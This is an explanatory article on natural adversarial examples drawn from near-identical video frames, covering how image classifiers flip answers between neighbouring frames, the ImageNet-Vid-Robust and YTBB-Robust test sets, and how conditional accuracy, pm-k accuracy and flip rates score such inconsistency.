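# Natural adversarial examples from near-identical video frames

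## What a natural adversarial example from video is

A natural adversarial example from video is an unedited frame that a vision model gets wrong, even though the model is right about a nearly identical frame recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. An early published example appears in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016), which shows two neighbouring frames of a fox that a reader cannot tell apart. A state-of-the-art network of the time gave the label "fox" a score of 27% on the left frame and 63% on the right one. A program that accepts only labels scoring above 50% would have found the fox only in the right frame.

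### Labels, scores and flips

The network in this example is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Researchers trained many of the classifiers in this literature on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs with 1,000 labels. The classifier computes a class score for every label, and in the usual design the scores add up to 100%. Most tests take the label with the highest score, the "top-1" label, as the answer, but the fox example uses a threshold. A score of 63% must be the highest, while a score of 27% may or may not be, depending on the scores of the other labels. The fox pair therefore shows a change of answer under the threshold rule, but not necessarily under the top-1 rule.

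Accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's answer matches the label people gave. Inception, the network that Zheng and colleagues aimed to stabilize with a method they call stability training, had a state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy of 77.8% on ImageNet. Accuracy scores each image separately, even when two images show the same fox in the same pose.

A flip is a change in a model's answer between two images that people judge to be alike. When a classifier runs on a video one frame at a time, its answer can flip repeatedly, for example from "fox" to "no fox" and back. This is called flicker, and anyone who has applied an image model to video has probably seen it. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues write that practitioners treat flicker as an unfortunate but unavoidable property of single-image models. They also write that flickering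 classifications have reportedly led to fatal crashes, and cite a US National Transportation Safety Board report on a collision between a developmental self-driving vehicle and a pedestrian.

To study flips, researchers choose one frame of a video as the reference, called the anchor frame, and compare it with the frames just before and after it, called the neighbouring frames. In an example from Shankar and colleagues, an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it, labelled a fox correctly in the anchor frame but called it a sheep in a nearby one. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show an otter whose posture barely changes while the score for the correct class drops abruptly. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, print runs of frames,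 taken 15 times a second, over which the answers of a network called ResNet-50 keep changing, even though its accuracy on their task was 85.5%.

Gu and colleagues add that they picked these examples by hand to show the model at its most brittle. Pairs like these, and the fox and otter pairs above, show that flips happen, but not how often.

### An adversarial example without an adversary

The word "adversarial" comes from a different line of work. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, quote the standard definition of an adversarial example as an input built on purpose to make a model err. In image recognition, the attacker usually starts from a real photograph and changes it slightly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that people often do not notice the change. But the definition does not require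 the change to be imperceptible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses this because an adversarial example that had to be imperceptible could never, by definition, fool a person.

In practice most researchers do keep the change small, and they set a limit on how far any single pixel value may move. Gu and colleagues take 16 as a typical limit, on the scale of 0 to 255 that digital images use. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, put the idea in symbols. Let *x* be an image with correct label *y*, let *f* be the classifier and let η be a change too slight for people to see. The altered image *x* + η is adversarial if

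*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x* + η) ≠ *y*.

The definition for video keeps the two conditions but replaces *x* + η with a neighbouring frame *x*′ that the camera recorded. The conditions become *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, and no one has to compute a perturbation. A flip is the looser condition *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*′). If a model labels the fox a dog in one frame and a sheep in the next, it has flipped, but it was wrong both times, so neither frame is a natural adversarial example in the sense used here. If it labels the fox a dog in every frame, it is wrong throughout but never flips.

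The difference between *x* and *x*′ is a natural perturbation, meaning that it came from motion, light or the camera, not from later editing. A synthetic perturbation is a change that software makes to an image, whether or not it is meant as an attack. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted a picture of butterflies two pixels to the left, and a model that answers questions about images changed its answer from "yes" to "no". This perturbation is synthetic because software made the second picture, even though nobody searched for a shift that would change the answer.

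Other writers use "natural" more broadly, which makes the literature easy to misread. Zheng and colleagues say it was an open question whether small label-changing perturbations could occur without deliberate human intervention until they documented such cases. The fox frames fit that description. Most of their measurements, however, concern JPEG compression, thumbnail resizing and cropping, which they call natural because pictures on the internet undergo them all the time. Ten years later, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, use "natural perturbations" for shifts, rotations and even text pasted over the image. All of these image edits count as synthetic below.

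### Two uses of one name

"Natural adversarial example" has two meanings. The better-known meaning, which is unrelated to video, is a real image that someone selected because models get it wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the phrase this meaning with ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 photographs in 200 of the ImageNet classes. They downloaded many pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. If either version recognised the object in any of ten crops of a picture, or gave the correct class a score above 15%, they discarded the picture. They then picked clear images by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures, had 8,925 after the filter and 1,452 after a second pass for variety, and kept 80. Other networks also failed on the selected images. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, got about 2% of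 ImageNet-A right, whereas the researchers put human accuracy at roughly 90%.

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies this meaning to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Here the adversarial item is an image together with a question, easy for people and hard for models. The benchmark contains pairs of similar images whose captions an image-matching model mixed up. ChatGPT then wrote questions with a different correct answer for each image. A model therefore fails if it gives the same answer for both images, whereas a good model should give the same answer for neighbouring video frames.

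The second meaning, and the one used from here on, is a real image that a model misclassifies although it classifies a near-identical real image correctly. Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021) titled their paper *Really natural adversarial examples* to distinguish this meaning from ImageNet-A. They fixed a webcam in front of a motionless pen, recorded a hundred frames and gave them to Xception, a network trained on ImageNet. Its top label was "revolver" for 60% of the frames and "fountain pen" for others. In a second set-up, a microscope camera filmed a single-celled alga, again with nothing moving, and a detector trained on such algae assigned the wrong species group in 33 of 90 frames. (That is 37%; the 63% printed in the paper as the "success rate" of the natural adversarial examples is the share that the detector got right.) The experimenters chose the pen's position by watching the live output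 and moving the pen until the labels began to jump, so the result shows that camera noise can be enough to change an answer, but not how often it would do so for a randomly placed pen.

The two meanings differ in the comparison they allow. When a network mislabels an ImageNet-A photograph, the object may be small, the background odd or the pose rare, and you can't tell from the photograph alone which of these caused the error. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds. To test this, they had to add detection models that first locate the object. The best of these reached 53.95% on ImageNet-A, well above the ordinary classifiers on which they were built, so backgrounds do seem to be an important cause of the errors. But this inference required an experiment, and it applies to the set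 as a whole rather than to any single photograph.

A misclassified video frame can be compared with a nearly identical frame that the network classified correctly. If the network recognises a fox in one frame but not in the next, it can recognise that fox in that pose and against that background, so the error must come from the small difference between the frames. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause was, for example, a slight movement or sensor noise, but it rules out many of the explanations that remain open for ImageNet-A.

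Some cases fall between the two meanings. Three years before ImageNet-A, Rozsa and colleagues had used the term "natural adversarial" for a real photograph that a network gets wrong but would get right after an imperceptible, computed correction. Their networks classified attributes of faces, such as whether a person looks young, and nearly 73% of the misclassified training photographs were of this kind. Such a photograph has a near-identical partner, but software made the partner. While collecting ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues also found a swimming alligator whose predicted label varied erratically from frame to frame. The classifiers labeled other pictures of the animal "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". An image can evidently be hard to classify on its own and also belong to a sequence in which the model's label changes between frames.

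### The argument

Taken together, the studies of video frames make a case against image classifiers that runs as follows.

1. Two images look alike to people and deserve the same answer.
2. The model answers them differently.
3. Bad labels, video compression and the choice of score do not explain the difference.
4. Tests with synthetic perturbations do not reveal it.

Therefore the model lacks a steadiness that ordinary accuracy does not measure.

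Premise 1 makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. The image pairs in *NaturalBench* look similar but have different correct answers. In a third of a second of video, a fox can turn its head away or the camera can swing and blur the picture, and then a change of answer may be reasonable. Frames that are close in time don't always look alike, so someone has to check them. Shankar and colleagues had people do this for the two test sets they built, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

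One fox video is enough to satisfy premise 2 for one network, but a claim about classifiers in general requires testing many models on many videos, chosen without regard to how the models behave on them.

Premise 3 deals with the suspicion that the flips are an artefact of the test. Suppose a frame shows a dog and a cat, but the annotators recorded only the dog. A model that switches from "dog" to "cat" is then marked wrong for a correct answer. Compression could also cause flips, because video files store many frames partly as references to other frames, and some frames may carry damage that a viewer overlooks but that affects a network. The result also depends on the score threshold. In the fox pair, a threshold of 50% gives the two frames different answers, while 20% would count both as foxes and 70% would count neither, although the network's output is the same in all three cases. Zheng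 and colleagues' claim that any reasonable threshold separates the frames is therefore too strong, but a gap of 36 points between two images that look identical is strange whatever the threshold.

Premise 4 supports the need for video test sets, whereas the first three premises support the conclusion about the models. Blurring, shifting or attacking a photograph with software is quick, but collecting video frames and having people check them is slow. If models that withstand the software changes were also steady on video, the quicker tests would be enough, and frames would add little except realism. The flips would be just as real, so the conclusion about the models would still stand.

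The conclusion also depends on the fact that two classifiers can have the same accuracy but differ in how often their predictions flip between frames of the same clip. Suppose classifiers A and B are tested on 100 video clips of 20 frames each, and both label 1,600 of the 2,000 frames correctly. A gives one constant wrong label throughout each of 20 clips and makes no mistakes in the other 80, so its predictions never flip within a clip. B misclassifies four scattered frames in every clip, so its predictions flip in all 100. Both are 80% accurate, and both would score close to that on a test set of one randomly chosen frame from each clip.

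## When two video frames count as the same image

A test can tell classifiers A and B apart only if it keeps the frames of each clip together and someone decides which of those frames should get the same answer. Researchers have built such tests from existing videos that other teams collected and labelled. They either assume that the frames around an anchor frame look the same or ask people to check.

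### YouTube frames without a human check

Gu and colleagues relied on how close together the frames were in time. Their frames come from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of about 380,000 video segments in which annotators drew boxes around people, animals and everyday objects. Real, Shlens and colleagues (2017) wanted footage like that from a hand-held phone, so they kept only videos with fewer than 100 views, which removed many professionally edited clips. They cut these videos into segments of about 19 seconds. To find the rarer objects, they ran image classifiers over the videos once a second and discarded those that seemed unlikely to show any of the collection's 23 classes. Annotators then labelled the remaining segments, also at one frame per second.

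Gu and colleagues drew 56,209 anchor frames at random from these videos, each from a different shot of a single object. They used some anchors to train the networks and others to test them. For each test anchor, they added the five frames before it and the five after it, at 15 frames per second, so the farthest neighbouring frame is a third of a second away. They gave each neighbouring frame the same label as its anchor.

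They do not describe anyone checking the pairs by eye and removing those in which the object or the camera had moved too far.

Missing labels are a further problem. Annotating several classes per segment would have taken too long, so Real and colleagues favoured segments that usually contained only one, and a cat in a segment chosen for its dog could go unlabelled. They saw the effect when they tested a detector trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector scored 0.41 at finding people in COCO and only 0.12 in the YouTube frames. The score improved when they tested only frames in which annotators had boxed a person, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably real people without a label.

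The instructions for drawing boxes allow another kind of error, because annotators could box an object that was unrecognisable in the frame itself if they could work out from other frames what it was. Real and colleagues show a frame from a train video that was boxed this way. A classifier that receives only that frame lacks the annotator's context, so its failure to find the train would be weak evidence of unsteadiness.

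### Two sets with human review

*A Systematic Framework for Natural Perturbations from Videos* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a dataset of video frames that people had compared by eye. The final version, published in 2021, added YTBB-Robust, for which Shankar and colleagues reviewed a subset of Gu and colleagues' anchor frames.

The videos for ImageNet-Vid-Robust come from ImageNet-Vid, a collection used to train object detectors. Its validation set has 1,314 videos, and its labels are much denser than those of YouTube-BoundingBoxes because annotators marked in every frame which of 30 object classes were present. Shankar and colleagues picked one anchor frame at random from each video. Using one anchor per video keeps a long clip of an awkward object from dominating the results, and choosing it at random prevents hand-picking of failures. They then took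 the ten frames on each side, or fewer if the anchor was near the start or end of the video. At about 30 frames per second, the usual rate in this collection, the window extends a third of a second in each direction.

The YouTube frames first needed better labels, so reviewers looked at each anchor frame on its own and added any labels the original annotators had missed. Of the 2,030 anchors that ended up in YTBB-Robust, 834 (41%) needed this correction. The reviewers copied the labels to the neighbouring frames and checked them when comparing pairs. If a frame has several correct labels, a model gets credit for any one of them, so switching from "dog" to "cat" in a picture of both does not count as a mistake, though it can in Gu and colleagues' set.

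Most of the networks that Shankar and colleagues tested had been trained on the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, which are far more specific than video classes such as "dog" or "bird". They matched the labels to the classes using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The 30 classes of ImageNet-Vid cover 288 ImageNet labels, while one YouTube class, the skateboard, has no counterpart in ImageNet. Under this matching, a network that labels a dog "beagle" in one frame and "basset hound" in the next is right both times, so the test is more lenient than one that counts every change in the top label.

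Next, four expert reviewers checked the pairs, each consisting of an anchor and one of its neighbouring frames. They judged whether the label was correct and whether the frames were similar. They had to mark a pair as dissimilar if there was significant motion, a significant change in background or blur, or if a distinctive feature of the object was visible in only one of the frames. A reviewer who could not decide marked the pair as unsure. The reviewers saw one pair at a time because of change blindness, the tendency of people to miss even large changes between views of a scene. Shankar and colleagues feared that a reviewer who watched the whole clip, or saw a group of frames at once, would overlook differences and accept too many pairs.

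| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 | 3,781 |
| Anchors kept | 1,109 | 2,030 | 3,139 |
| Pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 | 71,660 |
| Pairs kept | 21,070 | 36,827 | 57,897 |

(Shankar and colleagues describe the 57,897 as images, but their own table counts pairs, so the anchors come on top.)

About one pair in five failed the review. The anchors in YTBB-Robust are a subset of those that Gu and colleagues had used unchecked, so unless that subset was unusual, a similar share of the pairs in their set would probably have failed too.

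Many of the rejected pairs were removed along with their anchors. The 1,109 anchors that remain in ImageNet-Vid-Robust started with at most 22,180 neighbouring frames, and 21,070 of these are still in the dataset, so at least 95% passed. In YTBB-Robust, at least 90% passed. The typical anchor either kept almost all of its neighbouring frames or was dropped.

The review may not remove every bias. Shankar and colleagues suspect that the classifiers used to collect YouTube-BoundingBoxes favoured videos that are easy for such networks, which would make models look steadier than they are. Real and colleagues had foreseen this problem, so they set the classifiers' thresholds low and relied on annotators to weed out the many unsuitable videos that got through. This should reduce the bias, but any that remains is also in YTBB-Robust. ImageNet-Vid avoids it because people selected its videos.

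### How the rules handle hard cases

Reviewers had to reject a pair if, for example, a dog looked into the camera in the anchor frame but had turned its head away five frames later. Anyone would call it a dog in both frames, but the face is a distinctive feature and only one frame shows it. This rule is cautious because it removes pairs on which a robust model should arguably give the same answer, which lowers the measured failure rate, if anything.

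Blur is less clear-cut. A sharp anchor with a blurred neighbour fails the test, but the rule about changes in blur gives no reason to reject two equally blurred frames. Shankar and colleagues do mention that the review removed some blurry anchors. In any equally blurred pairs that passed, the object may be hard to make out in both frames. A classifier may then be right about the first frame partly by luck, and its error on the second is less surprising than an error on a clear picture.

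In a fast pan, the camera may follow a cyclist whose size and pose stay the same while the street behind changes completely. The rule about backgrounds excludes two frames like these, but it allows two frames from a slow pan that moves everything by a few pixels. The published rules give no number for when a change becomes "significant", such as a limit on how far an object may move or how much of the background may be new. In practice, two frames are "similar" if a reviewer trained in these rules accepted them.

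The published numbers suggest that only one reviewer judged most pairs. In the 2019 version, Shankar and colleagues write that the four reviewers individually went through 6,500 pairs, and four times 6,500 is almost exactly the 26,029 pairs reviewed for ImageNet-Vid-Robust. In a second round, all four discussed the pairs marked as dissimilar, wrongly labelled or unsure, and counted a frame as similar only if a strict majority, at least three of the four, said so. Pairs that the first reviewer had accepted did not go to this vote, so it could reverse a hasty rejection but not a hasty acceptance.

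A few wrong acceptances could have a large effect on the scores, because Shankar and colleagues use pm-k accuracy, which gives a model credit for an anchor only if it is right on every similar frame around it. An anchor in ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 19 such frames on average. If reviewers had wrongly accepted 1% of the frames at random, about 17% of the anchors would have at least one wrongly accepted frame. The true effect on the scores would be smaller, since mistakes probably cluster in a few fast-changing videos and a model may still be right on some of the wrongly accepted frames. Because only one reviewer checked each pair in the first round, the rate of wrong acceptances can't be estimated from the data.

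### Similar, same label, indistinguishable

Two images can "look the same" in several senses. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between indistinguishable and content-preserving changes that an attacker may make to an image. A person cannot detect an indistinguishable perturbation, even when comparing the result with the original. A content-preserving perturbation may be obvious as long as the content survives. One of the paper's examples is someone who illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture to evade an automatic filter. Viewers notice the cropping but tolerate it because they can still watch the fight.

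The same standards apply to video frames, although no attacker is involved. The weakest standard requires only that both frames have the same correct label, as two frames of a dog do before and after it turns its head. Similarity, in the reviewers' sense, is stricter and excludes that pair, but it allows differences that a viewer could point out, such as an ear that has moved. Two frames are indistinguishable only if a viewer could not tell them apart.

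The reviewers checked the label and the similarity, but nobody asked them whether they could tell the frames apart. One way to test that would be to show both frames, then show one of them again and ask which it was. Even so, Shankar and colleagues write that failures occur when neighbouring frames are "imperceptibly different", and Gu and colleagues call the differences in their printed examples "visually imperceptible". Both descriptions may well fit individual examples, but neither team showed that they hold for a whole test set.

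The argument against the classifiers does not depend on the stronger wording. A person who notices that the fox's ear has moved still calls the animal a fox, which is all premise 1 requires. But the wording matters when comparing these failures with invisible attacks, because a model that fails on a visibly moved ear has a different weakness from one that fails on a change nobody can see.

The standard for labels also differs between video and edited images. A photograph altered by software no longer shows a real scene, so it is hard to say what its correct label is. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* therefore had to assume that its changes were too small to alter the true class, and it used the original photograph's label. In a video, the fox in front of the camera remains a fox, so its label is true of every frame that shows it. But a label can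 be true of the scene even when the frame doesn't show enough to recognise the animal, as in the case of the train.

### Can people name the object in a single frame?

Neither Gu and colleagues nor Shankar and colleagues report how accurately people name the object when they see one of these frames alone, as the classifier does. The reviewers had an easier task. They were given the label and only had to confirm it, and they saw each neighbouring frame next to its anchor. If a bird was clear in the anchor and a brown smudge in its neighbour, they could use the anchor to identify the smudge.

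Some of the same researchers measured human accuracy on photographs. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to use all 1,000 ImageNet labels and tested them on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same labels. On the 590 object classes, the human labellers were 4% more accurate than the best model on ImageNet and 11% more accurate on ImageNetV2. People would therefore likely do well on clear video frames too. The results are weaker evidence for unclear frames. Real and colleagues point out that collections of photographs tend to favour pleasing views of an object, whereas a frame from the middle of a video may show it half hidden or from an odd side.

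A direct test could adapt the experiment on time-limited humans, in which 38 people each completed between 140 and 950 trials. In each trial, they saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to say, for example, whether it had shown a cat or a dog. The short display was meant to cause errors, and a test with video frames could allow more time. It would have to show the anchor to some people and the neighbouring frame to others, so that nobody could answer from memory. If people did equally well on both, the results would directly support premise 1. If they did noticeably worse on the neighbouring frames, some of the models' apparent unsteadiness would be due to those frames being harder for people too.

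### Does the review, the compression or the frame rate explain the errors?

Shankar and colleagues ran several checks on whether the errors come from the test set rather than the models. They measured the accuracy drop, which is the accuracy on anchor frames minus the pm-k accuracy, in percentage points.

If models failed mainly because a dog had turned around or the camera had swung, then removing such pairs during the human review should have eliminated most of the drop in accuracy. Shankar and colleagues tested this with ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, which they had trained further on frames from the source collections. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the review raised the accuracy on anchors from 80.3% to 84.8% and the pm-k accuracy from 64.1% to 70.2%. The reported drop shrank from 16.2 points to 14.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 10.0 to 8.9 on YTBB-Robust, although the accuracies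 printed next to these figures give drops of 14.6 and 8.2 after the review. With either set of figures, more than four-fifths of the drop remains.

This is good evidence that obvious changes are not the main cause. Errors were more frequent on frames farther from the anchor, and the review reduced errors most on those frames, as expected if it removed pairs with visible changes. The review cannot show how many of the remaining errors involve smaller changes that a viewer would notice but a reviewer would let pass.

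Compression is harder to rule out. A video file stores a few frames as complete pictures, called i-frames. It stores the rest partly as references to other frames: p-frames refer to earlier frames, and b-frames refer to both earlier and later ones. The pm-k score uses the worst frame in each group, so if one type carries more damage than the others, it would affect the score disproportionately. Shankar and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ImageNet-Vid-Robust with one type of frame removed at a time. The last column of the table below is an estimate that does not come from their paper and is explained after the table.

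| Frames in the test | Anchors | Accuracy on anchors | pm-k accuracy | Drop (points) | Neighbouring frames per anchor (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,109 | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 | 19 |
| Without i-frames | 1,104 | 84.7% | 70.3% | 14.4 | 19 |
| Without b-frames | 699 | 85.4% | 73.2% | 12.2 | 12 |
| Without p-frames | 415 | 83.9% | 73.7% | 10.2 | 7 |

Shankar and colleagues call these differences modest and conclude that compression is not a significant cause. But the drop is almost a third smaller without p-frames than on all frames, so p-frames seem at first to be a cause.

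A simpler explanation is that the models had fewer chances to fail. The three reduced tests lost 5, 410 and 694 anchors, which add up to exactly 1,109, so each removal evidently took away the anchors of that type as well as the neighbouring frames. Because the anchors are a random sample, the neighbouring frames should have a similar mix of types, with about 63% p-frames, 37% b-frames and fewer than 1% i-frames. Without p-frames, an anchor would keep about 7 of its 19 neighbouring frames. This rough estimate is probably a little low, because the remaining anchors tend to come from videos with many b-frames. A model that has to be right on 7 frames will pass more often than one that has to be right on 19, whatever the compression, and the drop does shrink as the estimated number of frames falls.

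Chance may also explain some of the difference. With only 415 anchors, a drop of 10.2 points has an uncertainty of about three points either way. A fair comparison would keep the number of neighbouring frames equal, for example by removing the same number of frames at random and checking whether the drop shrinks as much as it does without the p-frames. But even if the p-frames caused the whole difference, 10.2 of the 14.6 points would remain without them.

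The test is limited, however, because every frame in these files, including the i-frames, has been compressed. Shankar and colleagues also tested networks trained on artificially degraded photographs, including some with JPEG compression. If compression damage caused the errors, these networks should have lost less accuracy. Their median drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 15.6 points, compared with 15.0 for networks without this training. This is weak evidence against compression as the main cause, because video compression may damage images differently from JPEG compression.

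A positive result would still have meant that the model was unstable, if viewers could not see the damage that changed its answer. But the perturbation would have come partly from software, so the frames would have been less different from synthetic tests than their makers intended.

The remaining check compares videos by frame rate, because ten frames cover more time at a lower rate and the scene has longer to change. Shankar and colleagues found accuracy drops of 14.0 points at 25 frames per second, 12.8 at 29 and 16.6 at 30. If the longer time span caused the errors, the drop should have been largest at 25 frames per second, but it was largest at 30. The gap between 29 and 30 can hardly come from timing, since ten frames last about a third of a second at both rates. Accuracy on anchors was also much lower at 30 frames per second, 78.3% against 87.7%, so these videos may simply be harder.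 With about 300 to 400 videos in each group, some of the variation is probably chance. The three groups cover 89% of the set but only a narrow range of rates. ImageNet-Vid also contains videos with as few as 9 frames per second, where ten frames last more than a second, and for those the reviewers' judgement is the only check that the frames still look alike.

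## How inconsistency is scored

Suppose a model labels 19 of 20 similar frames correctly. The one error can count as a loss of 5% of the frames or as a failure on the whole group. Gu and colleagues averaged over frames, and their models lost only about 3%. Shankar and colleagues counted a group as failed if the model got any frame wrong, and the median drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 16 points. Most of the gap between the two results comes from this difference in scoring.

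### Conditional accuracy

Gu and colleagues start from the anchors that a model classifies correctly and measure how often it is also right on a neighbouring frame. If *x* is the anchor, *x*′ the neighbouring frame and *y* the correct label, then

conditional accuracy = P( *f*(*x*′) = *y* | *f*(*x*) = *y* ),

where the vertical bar means "given that". They calculate this separately for frames one, two, three, four and five steps from the anchor, and average the five results to get one figure per model.

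Gu and colleagues point out that subtracting the accuracy on neighbouring frames from the accuracy on anchors, though simpler, is useless for unedited video, because neighbouring frames are no harder than anchors. The anchor is a random frame, so its neighbour could just as well have been the anchor. A model will therefore go from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, and the two kinds of change cancel. Tests with edited photographs often use this kind of subtraction, for example to compare sharp pictures with blurred copies.

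For example, a model with an accuracy of 88% and a conditional accuracy of 97% is tested on 1,000 anchors, each paired with one neighbouring frame. It is right on both frames in 854 pairs, wrong on both in 94, right only on the anchor in 26, and right only on the neighbour in 26. Its accuracy is 88% on both the anchors and the neighbours, so the difference is zero, even though it gets one frame right and the other wrong in 52 pairs.

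Such changes can nearly cancel on edited images too. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate items on a computer screen, such as a button the user wants to click. When the researchers altered the screen's visual style, 378 of 4,680 predictions went from right to wrong and 320 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but 14.9% of the predictions had switched between right and wrong.

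Conditional accuracy also has a weakness for comparing models, because it scores each model only on the anchors that model got right. A weak model may therefore be scored mostly on easy anchors, where its predictions are also likely to be steady.

### pm-k accuracy

Shankar and colleagues' pm-k accuracy is stricter. For each anchor *aᵢ* with label *yᵢ*, let *S*ₖ(*aᵢ*) be the set of frames at most *k* steps away that the reviewers accepted as similar. Let the loss *L* be 0 if the model's answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. For *N* anchors,

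pm-k accuracy = 1 − (1/*N*) ∑ᵢ max *L*(*f*(*b*), *yᵢ*),

where the maximum runs over all frames *b* in *S*ₖ(*aᵢ*). A single wrong answer makes the maximum 1, so the score in effect tests each model on its worst frame near each anchor. Shankar and colleagues set *k* to 10 for their main results.

The formula has the same form as the usual score for adversarial attacks. If *S*ₖ(*aᵢ*) contained every image within a small pixel distance of the anchor, pm-k accuracy would be the accuracy against a perfect attacker limited to that distance. In video, the attacker can choose from at most 20 frames, all recorded by the camera.

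*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes average-case from worst-case robustness. Conditional accuracy is an average-case score because it gives the chance that a model classifies a randomly chosen neighbouring frame correctly. pm-k accuracy is a worst-case score, although the worst case is chosen from a few real images.

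Object detectors need a different version because they draw boxes as well as naming objects. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the annotated box by at least a set amount. Average precision combines the share of the detector's boxes that are correct with the share of the real objects that it finds. Its mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP). For the pm-k version, Shankar and colleagues replace each anchor with the similar frame on which the detector has the lowest average precision, counting only the classes present in that frame. They then compute the mAP on these replacements.

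### Flip rates

Both accuracies require a correct label for every frame. A flip rate doesn't, because it compares the model's answers only with each other. Hendrycks and Dietterich define one for sequences of images that they made with software, for example by sliding a photograph sideways one pixel at a time. The definition works equally well for video. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each,

flip probability = 1/(*m*(*n* − 1)) × ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ *I*( *f*(*xᵢ*,ⱼ) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ*,ⱼ₋₁) ),

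where *xᵢ*,ⱼ is frame *j* of sequence *i*, the second sum runs from *j* = 2 to *n*, and *I* is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. For random noise, where the frames have no natural order, they compare each frame with the clean first image instead.

These two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a model labels the first 11 frames of a 21-frame clip "dog" and the last 10 "cat". Only one of the 20 consecutive pairs differs, so the flip probability is 5%, but half of the 20 later frames differ from the first one. If the model alternates between "dog" and "cat" throughout, all 20 consecutive pairs differ, while the comparison with the first frame still gives 50%. Comparing consecutive pairs is therefore the better way to measure flicker, while comparing with a fixed frame measures how much of the clip is labeled differently from that frame.

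Papers define "flip rate" differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as a model's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, so a model with a flip rate of 100% flips as often as AlexNet. *GUI-Perturbed* defines it as the share of predictions that changed, which is the more common meaning and the one used here.

Missing labels therefore can't distort a flip rate, although harmless changes of answer, such as from "beagle" to "basset hound", still count as flips. More seriously, a program that answers "dog" for every picture has a perfect flip rate of zero, so a flip rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

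### Flipped pairs and affected images

Whatever counts as a flip, a researcher can report the share of pairs that flip or the share of images with at least one flip. Suppose each image has *m* variants, which may be neighbouring frames or edited copies. Let *p* be the share of all pairs that flip and *q* the share of images with at least one flip. The average image has *p* × *m* flipped pairs. All of these belong to the affected images, so if an affected image has *c* flipped pairs on average, *q* × *c* must equal *p* × *m*, and

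*q* = *p* × *m* / *c*.

The value of *c* lies between 1 and *m*. If every variant of an affected image flips, *c* equals *m* and the two shares are the same. If each affected image has just one flip, *q* is *m* times as large as *p*. Between these extremes lies the case in which flips occur independently of one another, where *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With 3% of pairs flipping, the share of affected images could be any of the following:

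| Variants per image | Every variant of an affected image flips | Flips are independent | One flip per affected image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 3% | 46% | 60% |

*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) measured both shares by cropping photographs at slightly different positions, as if the camera had turned a little. DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, changed its label for 2.4% of random one-pixel shifts, but 6.5% of the images had at least one shift that changed the label. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the share of shifts that changed the label rose only to 4.1%, while the share of affected images rose to 15.8%.

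Shifman and Weiss report both scores for six existing networks at four shift sizes. DINOv2 looks several times more fragile on one score than on the other, but at each shift size both scores rank the networks in the same order.

Flips can also be much more concentrated than this. Wani and colleagues report both shares for a vision-language model's answers to multiple-choice questions about pictures. Pasting text over the pictures changed 19.2% of the answers, and 23.9% of the pictures had at least one flip. If each picture had the same number of edited copies, the answer for an affected picture flipped on about 80% of them on average. Evidently, almost any text could change the answer for a minority of the pictures, while most were unaffected. Across all kinds of edits, 37.6% of the pictures had at least one flip.

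### Why one study found 3% and the other 16 points

The same arithmetic applies to the two video studies. Imagine two sets of ten videos. Each video has an anchor and five similar frames on each side, so each set has 100 neighbouring frames. A model classifies every anchor correctly but misclassifies three neighbouring frames in each set. In one set, all three errors are in the same video, at one, three and five frames after the anchor. In the other set, the errors are at the same distances but in three different videos.

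| | Errors in one video | Errors in three videos |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 110 frames | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Conditional accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| pm-5 accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 30 points |

Conditional accuracy is the same at every distance from the anchor, so the two sets would have identical figures even if accuracy were reported separately for each time gap, as Gu and colleagues do. On pm-5 accuracy, the same 3% loss becomes a drop of 10 or 30 points, depending on how the errors are spread.

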